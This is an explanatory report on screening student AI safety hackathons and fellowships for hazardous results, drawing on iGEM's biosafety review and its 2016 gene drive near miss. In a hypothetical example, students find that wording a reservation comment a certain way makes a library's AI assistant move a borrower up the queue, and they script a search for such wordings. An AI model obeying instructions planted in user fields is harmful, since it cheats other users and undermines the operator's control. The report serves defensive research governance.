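# Screening short-format student AI safety research for dangerous results

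## What short-format AI safety research is and what in it can be dangerous

Short-format AI safety research is research on the risks of AI systems done in a fixed period, from a weekend to a few months. Many of the researchers are students or otherwise new to the field. Some projects are red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Others measure how much a system could help someone do harm. The results are useful to people who build and defend AI systems, but some would be just as useful to people who want to abuse those systems. Organisers therefore screen projects for possible harm to others before the work starts, while it runs or before publication. Biology competitions and school science fairs faced the same problem earlier, and much of the evidence on screening comes from them.

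### Hackathons, competitions and fellowships

The hackathon is the shortest format. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, favours weekends because people anywhere can then show what they can do without interrupting their careers. For example, according to *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the announcement for the 2024 AI x Democracy Hackathon, teams of one to five people worked over a weekend and sent a PDF report to a jury, and the organisers wanted "actual demonstrations of potential dangers". Reports are short. Apart Research's *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* describes an event where they were four pages long. Events can be large. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, count more than 500 participants and 70 projects, from 26 countries, at a January 2026 hackathon on manipulation by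 AI. Mentors may answer questions, but usually nobody supervises a team, and the judges first see a project when it is finished.

Projects are published quickly. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) presented the four winning projects and encouraged readers to look at the 19 that did not win. Less than seven weeks after the January 2026 hackathon ended, its best teams could show posters at a workshop in Paris.

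A student competition runs for longer, usually weeks or months, and ends on a fixed date when teams show their work to judges. A teacher or an academic normally supervises. iGEM, an annual contest in which student teams engineer living organisms, is a well-documented example. A research fellowship also lasts a few months, but the organisers select the fellows, a mentor follows the work, and the usual product is a paper. Hackathons can lead to fellowships. At Apart, people who do well in a weekend hackathon move on to increasingly selective programmes aimed at peer-reviewed publication, so a weekend idea may get months of further work. Apart also looks for experienced technical people, so a novice in AI safety may be a very good programmer.

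Judges mostly reward projects that work. The *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* quotes three judging criteria from an event on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves: whether a project advanced the safety of agents, whether it solved a concrete problem in AI safety, and whether its method was sound and its code open to the judges' review. A working attack with its code attached could do well on all three criteria, none of which covers what a stranger might do with the code.

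### Information hazards and dual-use research

Suppose a town library lets an AI assistant manage the waiting lists for popular novels. Two students at a weekend event discover that wording the comment on a reservation in a certain way can get the assistant to move the borrower to the top of the list. They write a script that tries hundreds of wordings and keeps the ones that work. The library could use this script to find out which wordings trick its assistant, but an impatient borrower could also use it to jump the queue.

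The students have done dual-use research, which is meant to do good but has results that could also do harm. The wording they found is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm directly or help someone cause it. The US government has a narrower category for the life sciences, dual use research of concern (DURC), which covers work that someone could misapply with little change to pose a significant threat to public health and safety. Even if the library script were biology, its potential harm would not be severe enough to qualify, because nobody's health depends on a novel.

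Nonlinear, an incubator for charitable projects, reviewed writing on information hazards for its own use and then published the review. It includes a rough procedure for deciding what to do with a finding. The first step is to judge the finding's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. A finding with low potency can be shared as usual. If potency is high, the next step is to judge whether others already have the finding or soon will. If it is already common, guarding against its use makes more sense than hiding it. The procedure recommends controlling the information itself only when a finding is both potent and rare.

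A hackathon idea may be worth withholding even if experts already know it, because others may not, and they are a bigger worry for an organiser than experts are. One argument in Nonlinear's review is that an idea an outsider develops in a day is probably obvious to experts, who most likely regard it as trivial. If so, a hackathon should seldom produce anything worth hiding. Two objections seem stronger than this argument. Florian Dorner, commenting on the review, answered that experts may know the idea and have agreed to keep quiet about it. Another objection, in the review itself, is that most criminals are not masterminds and may never think of a fairly simple idea themselves, but may pick it up once someone publishes it. The review gives the example of poisoning capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, which had long been feasible, but a burst of cases came only with the publicity.

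### Three kinds of danger

Some harm happens during the research itself. If the students test their script on the real library, borrowers lose their places in the queue before anyone starts writing the report. A team that attacks a live service without permission or collects private data also does harm at this stage. A careless team can cause such harm without intending to, even if no one ever reads the report.

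A released tool or dataset does harm when other people use it. Once a script is online, someone who understands nothing about AI can download and run it. The tool supplies labour and skill that its users would otherwise need, so the danger depends a good deal on how well it works and how easy it is to run.

The idea can also be dangerous without any code. One sentence in the report's summary saying that the assistant obeys instructions in the comment field would let a competent reader rebuild the script in an evening. Nonlinear's review separates ideas from implementation details in much the same way, and one contributor points out that the general idea may hold most of the danger when the hard step is realising that an abuse is possible. Ideas are also the hardest to take back. An organiser can delete a script and hope that few people have copied it, but can't make readers forget an idea,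 so a reviewer who is unsure has grounds to wait.

### What a novice can now finish in a weekend

The short deadline used to provide some protection, because a beginner with two days could describe an attack but would seldom finish a tool that carried it out reliably. AI models that write and run code have removed much of that protection.

The usual yardstick is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5,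 which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models had come close to that limit or passed it. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR's original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months.

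Sixteen hours is a weekend's work for one skilled person working eight hours a day. The figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model takes, and METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A team whose model fails on Friday evening can therefore try again on Saturday, perhaps running several copies at once.

Measured time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, if the human completion times were wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to a measured horizon of 16 hours, the true value could be between about 7 and 37 hours, and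 even 7 hours is most of a professional's working day.

What a team can do also depends on which AI models are available when it meets. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either an older or a newer Anthropic model assigned at random. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. The study covered only one task and had no group without AI, so it does not measure how much a beginner gains from having a model at all. It does suggest that an organiser should not judge what this year's teams can build by last year's submissions.

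Models are much weaker at tasks that have no automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a problem for screening, because an attack script can be checked automatically (the borrower either moves up the list or does not), while deciding whether the students should publish it takes judgement. AI therefore probably helps a novice more with building something hazardous than with noticing that it is hazardous, although none of these studies tested that directly.

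### Where an organiser can screen

The earliest point at which organisers can intervene is the choice of topics. They can leave a dangerous subject off the programme, as the planners of Apart's April 2026 hackathon on AI and biosecurity did when they ruled out tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. This takes little effort, and for the excluded subject it guards against all three kinds of danger, because no team starts the work. It doesn't prevent dangerous results from harmless topics. For example, "AI in public services" would pass any review of topics, and the library script would still be written. A ban also prevents any defensive work teams would have done on the subject, and a detailed list of forbidden topics may suggest dangerous projects to people.

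An organiser can also check plans before teams begin and review the work while it runs. Apart from the choice of topics, this is the only screening that can prevent harm during the work. For example, a reviewer who reads "we will test on the town library" can tell the students to build a mock library instead. But teams can't be sure in advance what they will find, and at a hackathon a plan may be out of date within hours. Changes are easier to catch in a fellowship, where a mentor who meets a fellow regularly can notice when the work changes direction. Many of these checks also begin with self-declaration, which requires participants to report if their project falls in a risky category. This works only if they recognise the risk, which is hardest for newcomers.

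In pre-publication review, the last stage, reviewers read the finished write-up, code and data and decide what to release, redact or withhold. They are judging an actual result rather than a forecast, so they can hold back a script and still publish the report. They can also arrange coordinated disclosure, in which the team first tells those who can fix a weakness and publishes only after it is repaired or an agreed time has passed. This review is too late to prevent harm done during the work, and it only partly protects against a dangerous idea, because the team already knows what it found, as does anyone who watched its demonstration or read its messages in the event's chat. If each of 70 teams can submit as much code as a professional writes in two days, reviewers also cannot read all of it closely in the week or two before the results appear.

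### Counting misses and lost participants

A catch is a project that would have done harm if reviewers had not stopped or changed it. A miss is a harmful project that they let through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that they stop or delay. A near miss is a case that caused no harm but showed that the safeguards would not have prevented harm.

Catches are fairly easy to count because each leaves a decision on record, though whether the stopped project would have done harm remains a judgement. A miss is recorded like any other approval, and comes to light only if someone traces harm back to the project or an outsider happens to read it and objects.

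Suppose reviewers at an event with 70 entries flag five as dangerous and are right about three. If the other 65 are harmless, the reviewers caught every dangerous project, but if seven of the 65 are dangerous, they caught only three of ten. The organiser's records would be the same in both cases. A second panel could re-read some of the approved projects, but a small sample would prove little. With seven dangerous projects among the 65, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in fifteen.

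It is better to have two panels read every entry independently and compare their lists. If one panel finds six dangerous projects and the other finds four, with three on both lists, then the second panel found half of the first panel's six. This suggests that it finds about half of all the dangerous projects, so its four imply a total of about eight. Together the panels found seven, so they probably missed one. This estimate assumes that a project missed by one panel is no more likely to be missed by the other. If some dangers are hard for anyone to see, both panels will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

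Nonlinear's review quotes a similar complaint about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information spreads it further. Writers keep citing the same ten or so examples, so "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator". Published stories about screening have the same problem, because they leave out the misses that nobody noticed.

Screening's effect on participation is also hard to measure, because organisers have no record of the people it deters. If entries fall from 70 to 55 in the year after an organiser introduces a risk form, the form may have put people off, but so may an exam timetable, a smaller prize or a duller theme. To tell these apart, the organiser needs a comparison group of similar people who faced no form in the same period. The organiser of an event with many sites could randomly choose half of them to use the form, then compare how many people registered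 at each site, how many finished and what they worked on. The comparison should include topics because screening succeeds when a student drops a dangerous project for a safe one, but does harm when a student drops a harmless project or leaves the field.

Evidence of that quality is scarce. Nonlinear's review lists barriers to new talent among the downsides of secrecy, and cites a survey in which a few respondents thought some groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts consider necessary. Those are impressions from people already in the community. A questionnaire handed out at the event would have the same weakness, because it would miss anyone the form had deterred from coming.

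## How the iGEM biology competition screens student projects

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM, grew out of a 2003 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students designed DNA to make cells blink. A non-profit foundation now runs it as a yearly contest. Teams from high schools and universities engineer living organisms, mostly microbes, by combining stretches of DNA that iGEM calls parts. *Meeting report* (Daumiller, de Ancos Jimeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical year, in which teams plan in the spring, work in the laboratory in the summer and write up the project on a website in the autumn. At the end of October they present it in Paris at an event called the Grand Jamboree. This long season gives iGEM several chances to look at a project before it is finished.

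### One team's season

Every iGEM team has to start with a safety form. In 2021 the first version was due on June 25, around when most teams move from planning to laboratory work, and teams had to update it whenever a change of plan altered the risks. iGEM's *Safety Form* (2021) has 32 questions. Students upload photographs of their laboratory, list their organisms and parts, describe their experiments, and explain what could go wrong and who is overseeing them. iGEM gives "We are engineering E. coli to cure liver cancer" as an example of a bad answer, because it lacks detail. The good version names the proteins involved and explains what they do to the tumour cells.

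Some of the questions are about misuse. Teams must imagine their project as a finished product and consider what safety, security or ethical risks its use would bring. Teams that do no laboratory work must answer too, because someone could misuse a software tool or simulation results. The lead-detecting team has little to report, but it might write that a family could trust a faulty sensor and drink water contaminated with lead.

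The students also compare their materials with the White List, iGEM's list of organisms, parts and activities that teams may use without asking permission. iGEM's *White List* (2018) relies on risk groups, a scale on which group 1 microbes are unlikely to make anyone ill and group 4 microbes cause severe disease that often has no treatment. The team's bacterium, a harmless laboratory strain of E. coli, is on the list. iGEM bans organisms in groups 3 and 4, as well as any part from a group 4 organism. If something is neither banned nor on the White List, the team must send iGEM a request, called a Check-In, and wait for approval.

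A list of permitted items suits beginners better than a list of forbidden ones. If iGEM only listed dangerous microbes, a student could go ahead with an unusual one that iGEM hadn't considered. Under the White List, which lists permitted items, that student has to ask first. The list's weakness is that most entries are single organisms or parts, while the danger may lie in what a team builds from them. In 2016 iGEM's reviewers overlooked a University of Minnesota project, partly because the team was not working with pathogens. iGEM now counts the project as a near miss.

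iGEM may add items to the list during a season, but it removes none until the Jamboree is over. A team that orders materials in May therefore knows that they will still be on the list in August. The price of this promise is that if a listed part turns out to be dangerous in June, it stays on the list for the rest of the season, and someone has to deal with each team that uses it.

In July the students decide to test their bacteria's dye on water fleas to see whether it would harm pond life. The list covers only a few standard laboratory animals, so they need a Check-In before they buy the fleas. Fish would require a separate Animal Use Form. iGEM's *Safety Check-In* (2021) has no deadline, and iGEM encourages students to fill it in themselves rather than leave it to their instructors. The requirement covers everything a team handles, so students who build a detector for a dangerous microbe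 must ask before testing it on that microbe, even though the microbe will not be part of the detector. iGEM expects to answer most requests within a few days, which is fast enough for a summer project but too slow for a weekend hackathon.

Meanwhile, outside specialists read the team's form. According to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, a 2021 article on cases from the competition, one company checks the parts with software that looks for hazardous sequences, and another has certified biorisk professionals review every project. These professionals look for hazards that a team has missed (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, *iGEM and Gene Drives*, 2022). For example, a reviewer might notice that the students have not explained how they will kill the bacteria after each test. The formal reviews take place when laboratory work begins and again when most teams have finished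 it.

Serious concerns go to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of volunteers that includes scientists, biosafety specialists and current and former regulators from several countries. The committee has the final say on safety, according to slides from iGEM (2020).

In one 2018 case, a European team wanted to use Salmonella genes to help its own harmless bacteria secrete proteins. It first asked about a strain on an international export-control list, but its Check-In named a different organism. When iGEM asked about the discrepancy, the team decided to use genes from a related strain that was not on the list. The committee and the team's university both judged that the team could manage the safety risk. But the team planned to buy the genes from Canada, and it was unclear whether export controls covered genes so similar to those of the listed strain. Canadian government experts, who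 had long served on the committee, suggested two ways to get a ruling, but neither was sure to produce one before the competition ended. The team avoided the problem by finding a supplier in the European Union.

Someone evidently read this team's request closely enough to notice that the organism had changed. The case also suggests that a competition benefits from having regulators among its reviewers, and that a difficult request can take much longer than a few days. But people at iGEM selected this case for publication, so it may not be typical of how they handle requests.

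The lead-detecting team had to submit the final version of its form by October 1 in the 2021 season, and only an instructor or the team's principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for it, could do so. That person had to confirm that the form described the team's activities accurately and that the team had complied with all relevant laws and rules. This confirmation makes an experienced adult answerable for what the students did, although it doesn't prove that the adult watched them do it. iGEM (2016) told participants that approval of their forms only gave them permission to take part, and that iGEM could not certify that a project was completely safe.

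Reviewers and judges also read the team's website, which includes its results and laboratory notes. The website is written for a different purpose than the safety form, and may well describe work that students forgot to mention on the form, such as the use of water fleas. By the time reviewers read it, the experiment is over, and they can only penalise the team.

iGEM's written rules allow severe penalties. Breaking any of the ten rules in its *Safety Rules* (2019) can lead to immediate disqualification and referral to a second committee that deals with conduct. One rule forbids teams to release or deploy their projects outside the laboratory, so the students could not install their sensor in a neighbour's kitchen. Another requires teams to meet every safety deadline, so iGEM can disqualify a team for late paperwork. A lesser penalty, according to iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019), is the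 loss of eligibility for awards. iGEM may also report a team to its university. It also encourages teams to take the forms seriously by counting good safety work towards medals and giving a special award for it.

### How the system grew

iGEM had only five teams in 2004, and its early safety checks were light. iGEM's *Safety* (2008) put four questions to teams, for example whether their ideas raised any safety issues for researchers, the public or the environment. Teams could answer in a presentation, on their website or on a poster. According to Kuiken (2013), in *Managing environmental, health and security risks*, iGEM formed a biosafety committee in 2010 to screen all teams. iGEM's *Safety* (2012) lists five committee members and three MIT graduate students, who between them were to read every team's safety page and website.

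In *Biosafety Considerations of Synthetic Biology*, Guan, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) found that as iGEM added safety requirements, more teams reported on safety and their assessments generally improved, though gaps remained. These findings cover only what teams wrote, and a team can write well about safety and still be careless in the laboratory. In 2012 the judges took the safety answers into account, which gave teams a good reason to write more whether or not they worked differently.

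iGEM's *Safety* (2013) describes a more formal system. Teams first had to get whatever approval their own university required. All of them then completed a basic form, which an adviser signed, and those using mammalian cells or anything above risk group 1 completed an additional one, with some exemptions. Both forms were due on August 30. By that date a typical team had spent most of the summer in the laboratory, so reviewers who relied on the forms would often have learned of a hazardous experiment after it had happened. The later changes that matter most are probably the ones that moved review forward, to June for the first form and to before a team acquires its materials for the Check-In.

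MIT's Program on Emerging Technologies helped iGEM design the new screening. In a 2014 MIT thesis, *Bridging gaps in synthetic biology oversight*, McNamara used the competition as a case study and argued that university biosafety committees were a weak point in oversight. Yet in 2013 iGEM deferred to those committees whenever a team could document their approval. McNamara also concluded that scientists are the first line of defence and must be able to recognise the risks in their own work. The safety form depends on that ability because it is a self-declaration.

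In *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs*, McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues (2014) argued that stronger rules serve "to expand, not contract, the universe of acceptable projects". They reasoned that an organiser with good reviewers can permit some projects that it would otherwise have to ban. The later rules only partly support this. In 2013 a team that wanted to use a protein from a group 2 microbe generally had to fill in the additional form, but by 2018 most such proteins were on the White List. However, iGEM had also banned all parts from group 4 organisms by 2018, whereas in 2013 a team could ask to use them. Making low-risk work easier and banning the most dangerous work left iGEM's reviewers more time for the cases in between.

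In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, recommended a grant of $520,000 over three years for iGEM's safety and security work. The grant included $70,000 for a pilot workshop and $450,000 to pay a full-time employee for three years. The employee would help iGEM screen projects before teams started working with potentially dangerous materials, and would be available to advise the teams. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the competition would show what was currently possible in synthetic biology and that governments could use it to try out new rules. Its main reservation was that the competition alone might take up most of the new employee's time.

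Teams were already sending Check-Ins in 2016, so the grant probably did more to provide people to read the requests than to introduce new kinds of check. Dividing the $150,000 annual salary among the 353 teams that took part in 2019 gives a rough cost of about $425 a team. That leaves out the companies that review parts and projects, and the committee's volunteers, whose time an organiser without iGEM's reputation might have to pay for.

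iGEM reviews its rules every year, and it adapted them when the pandemic began. iGEM's *Safety and Security Hub* (2020) told teams not to plan any work with the live virus that causes COVID-19. Students could still work on tests, treatments or vaccines for the disease, but they needed a Check-In first.

The basic arrangement was still in place in 2025 and 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada, whose Centre for Biosecurity is a long-standing member of the committee, describes it in *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026). Competitors must assess the safety and security risks of their projects, including their dual-use potential. Committee members spend the year before the Jamboree writing policies and guidance and reviewing teams' safety forms. At the Jamboree, they deal with problems that judges have flagged and decide on penalties. The agency gives no deadlines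 or lists of permitted materials, so the details of the lead-detecting team's season date from 2018 to 2021 and may have changed since.

### What iGEM's records leave out

Every team files its safety form twice, so the 2019 teams should have submitted about 700 versions in total, plus any Check-Ins. McNamara, Lightfoot and colleagues reported screening findings from the 2013 competition. iGEM does not appear to have published totals since then for forms reviewed, Check-Ins received or refused, rule violations or disqualifications. Without those figures, nobody outside iGEM can tell how often reviewers change a project or whether teams face a real risk of disqualification.

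In 2017 and 2018, six teams declared that they were working on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. Millett and colleagues report that the committee found all six to be mistaken. These cases show that students can misread a rule and declare work it doesn't cover, but they don't show how many teams failed to declare work that they should have.

Some teams may not declare everything they should. Millett and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the system, write that many teams either don't know the rules or don't follow them, and that this is why iGEM checks each project in several ways. A 2018 survey by a student team from Bielefeld, Germany, also found gaps in students' knowledge. It collected 249 responses from members of 63 iGEM teams. Of those who answered, 61% did not know the definition of dual use, and 71% did not know the definition of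 dual use research of concern. 60% did not know whom to contact with questions or concerns, although iGEM printed an email address for such questions on its White List. People who answer a survey about dual use are probably more interested in it than their teammates, so the figures for all team members may be worse.

iGEM's form reduces the problem of vocabulary by asking in ordinary words whether someone could misuse the results. A student can answer that without having heard of dual use. Thinking of the misuse is harder, and here the Bielefeld team offers an encouraging example. It had planned to engineer bacteria that would digest electronic waste, then realised that someone could use them to destroy working electronics. It redesigned the project to capture metals from mine water instead. The danger was easy to overlook, because biosecurity reviews concentrate on disease and these bacteria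 would not have made anyone ill.

According to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, the students noticed the danger because earlier teams at their university had worked on dual use. This supports teaching the subject, though one case isn't enough to tell how often teaching works. It is hard to say whether the redesign prevented any harm, because the original bacteria would probably have damaged electronics only slightly, which would have made them a poor weapon. The case could therefore count as either a catch or a false alarm under the definitions used to count them.

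### Public safety forms

In 2021 iGEM made the contents of teams' safety forms public to keep the programme transparent. Some older forms are also online, including the one the Virginia team completed for iGEM (2020). An AI event could publish its own forms too, after weighing the advantages and risks.

The main advantage is that more people can find mistakes. A professional who reads hundreds of forms will know little about some of the organisms in them, while a specialist elsewhere may see at once that a team has misjudged one. New teams can also learn from earlier answers. Researchers benefit too. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, a study of how students and experts judge risk, could use real past projects because iGEM documents them extensively.

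iGEM asks teams to explain as fully as possible how their work could do harm, but a candid answer can itself be an information hazard. The better the answer, the more useful it is to someone looking for ideas for misuse. For most projects this hardly matters, because the worst harm anyone can think of is minor or obvious.

Screening matters more when students look for weaknesses in security measures, as some iGEM teams do. In 2013 a team from the University of Lethbridge in Canada tested whether companies that make DNA to order would notice disguised toxin genes, and the two companies that agreed to take part caught them. In 2017 another Lethbridge team tried a different kind of disguise on five companies, and none recognised the sequences. The students told the industry's screening consortium and worked with it to strengthen its procedures. This was red-teaming much like that at AI hackathons.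 Publishing full details of such a weakness before the companies had fixed it could help an attacker.

Publishing the forms may also lead teams to play down the risks, because rivals, journalists or future employers could read their answers. Reviewers would then learn less too. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens at iGEM.

Public forms can also compromise privacy. Until August 10, 2021, anyone could see the name and email address on a form. iGEM then restricted those details to the team, iGEM staff and the safety committee, but left the other answers public. It could restrict answers about misuse in the same way. Outsiders could still check which materials a team used and how it contained them, without seeing the team's ideas about how to cause harm.

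### Participation

iGEM grew even with screening in place. *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management* (Bao) gives the number of teams for four years between 2004 and 2023, and *iGEM 2021* (Moon, 2022) gives it for the year after the pandemic began.

| Year | Teams | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 | not given | Bao |
| 2019 | 353 | 6,375 | Bao |
| 2020 | 249 | 4,800 | Bao |
| 2021 | 350 | 7,314 | Moon |
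| 2023 | 397 | more than 8,000 | Bao |
| 2024 | more than 400 | not given | Daumiller and colleagues |
| 2025 | more than 400 | not given | Public Health Agency of Canada |

These figures rule out the most pessimistic view, that students will abandon a competition if they have to fill in long forms and wait for permission. Screening may still have deterred some teams. Synthetic biology grew much larger over these two decades, and iGEM became a well-known way into it, so the competition would probably have grown under almost any rules. If 450 teams would have entered in 2025 without the forms, and 400 entered with them, the forms would have kept out 50 teams even though the total looked healthy. iGEM applied its rules to all teams at once, so there is no comparison group.

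The number of teams also doesn't show how many changed topic. A team that drops an idea because the Check-In looks like too much trouble and builds something simpler still counts as one team. iGEM encourages some of these changes, for example by advising teams to replace banned organisms with safer substitutes. Millett and colleagues acknowledge that iGEM's gene drive policy may dissuade teams from working in that area at all.

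Screening was probably not the main cause of the 29% fall in the number of iGEM teams in 2020. iGEM added restrictions on coronavirus work that year, but they applied only to projects connected with COVID-19. Universities were closing laboratories and sending students home in the same months, which would have kept many teams away regardless of the rules. By 2021 the number of teams had almost recovered and there were more participants than in 2019, although teams still had to file safety forms and Check-Ins. The recovery doesn't show how many teams the forms deter in an ordinary year, because those teams would be missing from the figures for both 2019 and 2021.

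iGEM could learn more from records that it presumably already has. It could count the teams that registered but withdrew before their first safety form was due, and ask them why. It could also compare the plans in the June forms with the finished projects, and see whether teams that needed a Check-In changed course more often than teams that didn't. To find students who read the rules in the spring and never registered, it would have to ask at universities that sent no team.

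## The 2016 gene drive project that iGEM's reviewers missed

In 2016, iGEM's reviewers missed a University of Minnesota team's attempt to build a gene drive in yeast. A parent normally passes a gene to about half of its offspring, but it passes a gene drive to nearly all of them, so a few released individuals could spread the drive through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but an accidental release could alter a species in several countries at once, perhaps irreversibly.

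### What the students built

Swetlitz (2016) reported in *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive* that the idea came from a scientific paper by the Harvard geneticist George Church on how to make a gene drive. Some of the students read it, found it "super cool", and then began to worry about what could go wrong. So they decided to work on a second drive that would undo the effects of the first. They didn't know that other researchers had built such a drive in yeast the year before.

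To show that a recovery drive works, the students needed a gene drive for it to reverse. In their plan, the first drive would turn the yeast red and the second would restore its usual colour. They took the sequence from the material published with Church's paper and ordered the DNA from a company that gives it to iGEM teams for free.

Contaminated equipment and a fridge that wasn't cold enough delayed the students' lab work. By the October deadline, they had assembled two of the three parts of the recovery drive and none of the gene drive. But the abstract on their website, the Minnesota iGEM team's *Shifting Gene Drives Into Reverse* (2016), includes the words "we created both a gene drive and recovery drive". Perhaps the students wrote it before they knew how the lab work would turn out. A reviewer who relied on it would have thought the project was much further along than it was.

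The team took two genetic precautions. It planned to keep a key component of the drive separate from the rest, so that if any yeast escaped, the complete drive would not pass to all of its descendants. It also used a strain that survives only if someone keeps feeding it four nutrients. These precautions were the best reasons for thinking the hazard small, but the Minnesota iGEM team's *Team:Minnesota/Safety* (2016) describes neither. The page does mention gloves and steam-sterilised waste, and it explains that escaped yeast could change other yeast populations in unintended ways.

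### How the project got past each check

iGEM's Safety and Security Committee had seen gene drives coming. It discussed them at its annual safety meeting in September 2015, 13 months before the Minnesota team presented its work. Two people who were there remember the outcome differently. Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive researcher at MIT who attended as an adviser, told Swetlitz that the meeting had agreed to allow no gene drives at iGEM. Kenneth Oye, the committee's co-chair, remembered an exploratory discussion with no formal decision. Either the committee had no rule or it had one and told nobody, and the students would have been equally in the dark in both cases.

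Millett and colleagues write that the committee also expected to have several years to prepare a policy, but a student project followed only 11 months after a key paper showed that this kind of drive works in yeast. They seem to be counting from the paper's journal publication in late 2015. According to Swetlitz, the first published paper on such a drive was already eight months old at the September meeting, presumably because a draft had come out earlier, which would make the gap about 21 months. On the longer count, the committee looks less unlucky. It had over a year after its own discussion to write a policy that took only days once it tried.

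The next check compared the project with the White List. Millett and colleagues explain that the project involved nothing that would have made iGEM flag it. It used no organism or toxin on the US list of dangerous agents, nothing under export control, no part from a pathogen and no exotic or invasive species. It also fell outside the seven categories of pathogen experiment that biosecurity experts consider most open to misuse. iGEM was looking for things that make people ill or don't belong in the local environment, and baker's yeast is not one of them.

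However, iGEM may already have had a relevant rule. Many gene drives rely on Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place. iGEM's *Safety/WhiteList* (2015) required a Check-In from any team that put Cas9 into the genome of a sexually reproducing organism, and gave yeast as an example. iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2017) has nearly the same entry, so the rule was very probably in force in 2016. The Minnesota students may therefore have needed permission, which they apparently never requested.

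The students could easily have overlooked the rule. The 2015 entry does not contain the words "gene drive", so they would have had to recognise their project from a line about a protein. As a precaution, they also kept one component apart from the rest of the drive. If that component was Cas9, it was not going into the yeast's genome, and this safer design would have taken the project outside the rule's wording.

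An outside biorisk professional then read the team's general safety form and did not flag it. Millett and colleagues think many such professionals had probably not heard of gene drives in June 2016. To someone who didn't know the term, the project would have looked like harmless yeast and bacteria in an ordinary university laboratory. The first questionnaire about the project also came late. It was due on July 15, according to iGEM (2016), and students who had started planning in the spring could have ordered their DNA by then.

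iGEM also relied on the university to supervise its own team. The biosafety office at Minnesota had no reporting requirement for gene drives, and nobody had told it about the project. The office might not have known what to do with the information anyway. Evans and Palmer (2017), in *Anomaly handling and the politics of gene drives*, cite a 2016 report by the US National Academies which found that university biosafety committees might lack the expertise or resources to evaluate gene drives, and that they were not equipped to examine deliberate misuse.

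A university can easily fix the reporting problem. At UC San Diego, researchers must enter "gene drive" as a category in their list of materials, and the biosafety committee must approve a containment plan before the experiments begin. The Minnesota students knew they were building a gene drive, so they would presumably have declared it under such a rule, though the rule wouldn't catch people who don't realise they are building one.

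Several checks are safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks misses one dangerous project in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one in 600 gets past all four. But the people who checked the Minnesota project mostly expected a dangerous project to involve a pathogen or a toxin. If an unfamiliar kind of project gets past all four checks for the same reason, the last three add almost no protection.

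The last check was the team's website, and accounts conflict on whether it alerted iGEM to the gene drive. Millett and colleagues write that iGEM didn't realise the team was working on one until the students arrived to present the project. Swetlitz, writing about six weeks after the event, reported that safety officials already knew from the website and saw no immediate danger because they understood the team's precautions. Oye, who is also an author of the Millett paper, appears to be the source of Swetlitz's account. Some officials may have noticed the website shortly before the event while others did not. Even if someone did notice it, nobody seems to have contacted the students while they were still in the laboratory. They told Swetlitz that they were very surprised by the interest when they reached Boston.

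### Was the project dangerous?

On October 30, 2016, the team presented its work to an audience of hundreds. Oye was among those who questioned the students about safety. He wanted to make sure they knew what they were doing and to show everyone else in the room that gene drives require care even in research.

iGEM regards the case as a near miss. Esvelt told Swetlitz that the project was not dangerous, although he thought that undergraduates who want to try something similar should first talk to someone like him. Millett and colleagues acknowledge in their own account that leading gene drive researchers did not consider it dangerous.

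These judgements are compatible because Esvelt was judging the students' experiment, while iGEM was judging its own safeguards. The experiment was safe because the students had chosen a weak strain of yeast and a split drive, and never assembled the drive. iGEM's reviewers had not asked for any of that. A less careful team with the same idea could have filled in the same forms and received the same approval.

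It is harder to say how bad the outcome could have been. The project's full title mentioned mosquitoes, and a working drive in mosquitoes would be far more worrying than one in laboratory yeast. But the 2015 list required a Check-In before a team used any insect, so students who moved on to mosquitoes would have needed permission for the insects, though not necessarily for the drive. The gap in iGEM's screening was therefore narrower than the phrase "near miss" might suggest, and mainly affected organisms that teams could use freely, such as yeast, a common laboratory worm and a few plants.

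iGEM found the gap in its screening only because the students were open enough about their work to put "Gene Drives" in the title. The case is not a miss in the strict sense of a harmful project that reviewers let through.

### The new policy

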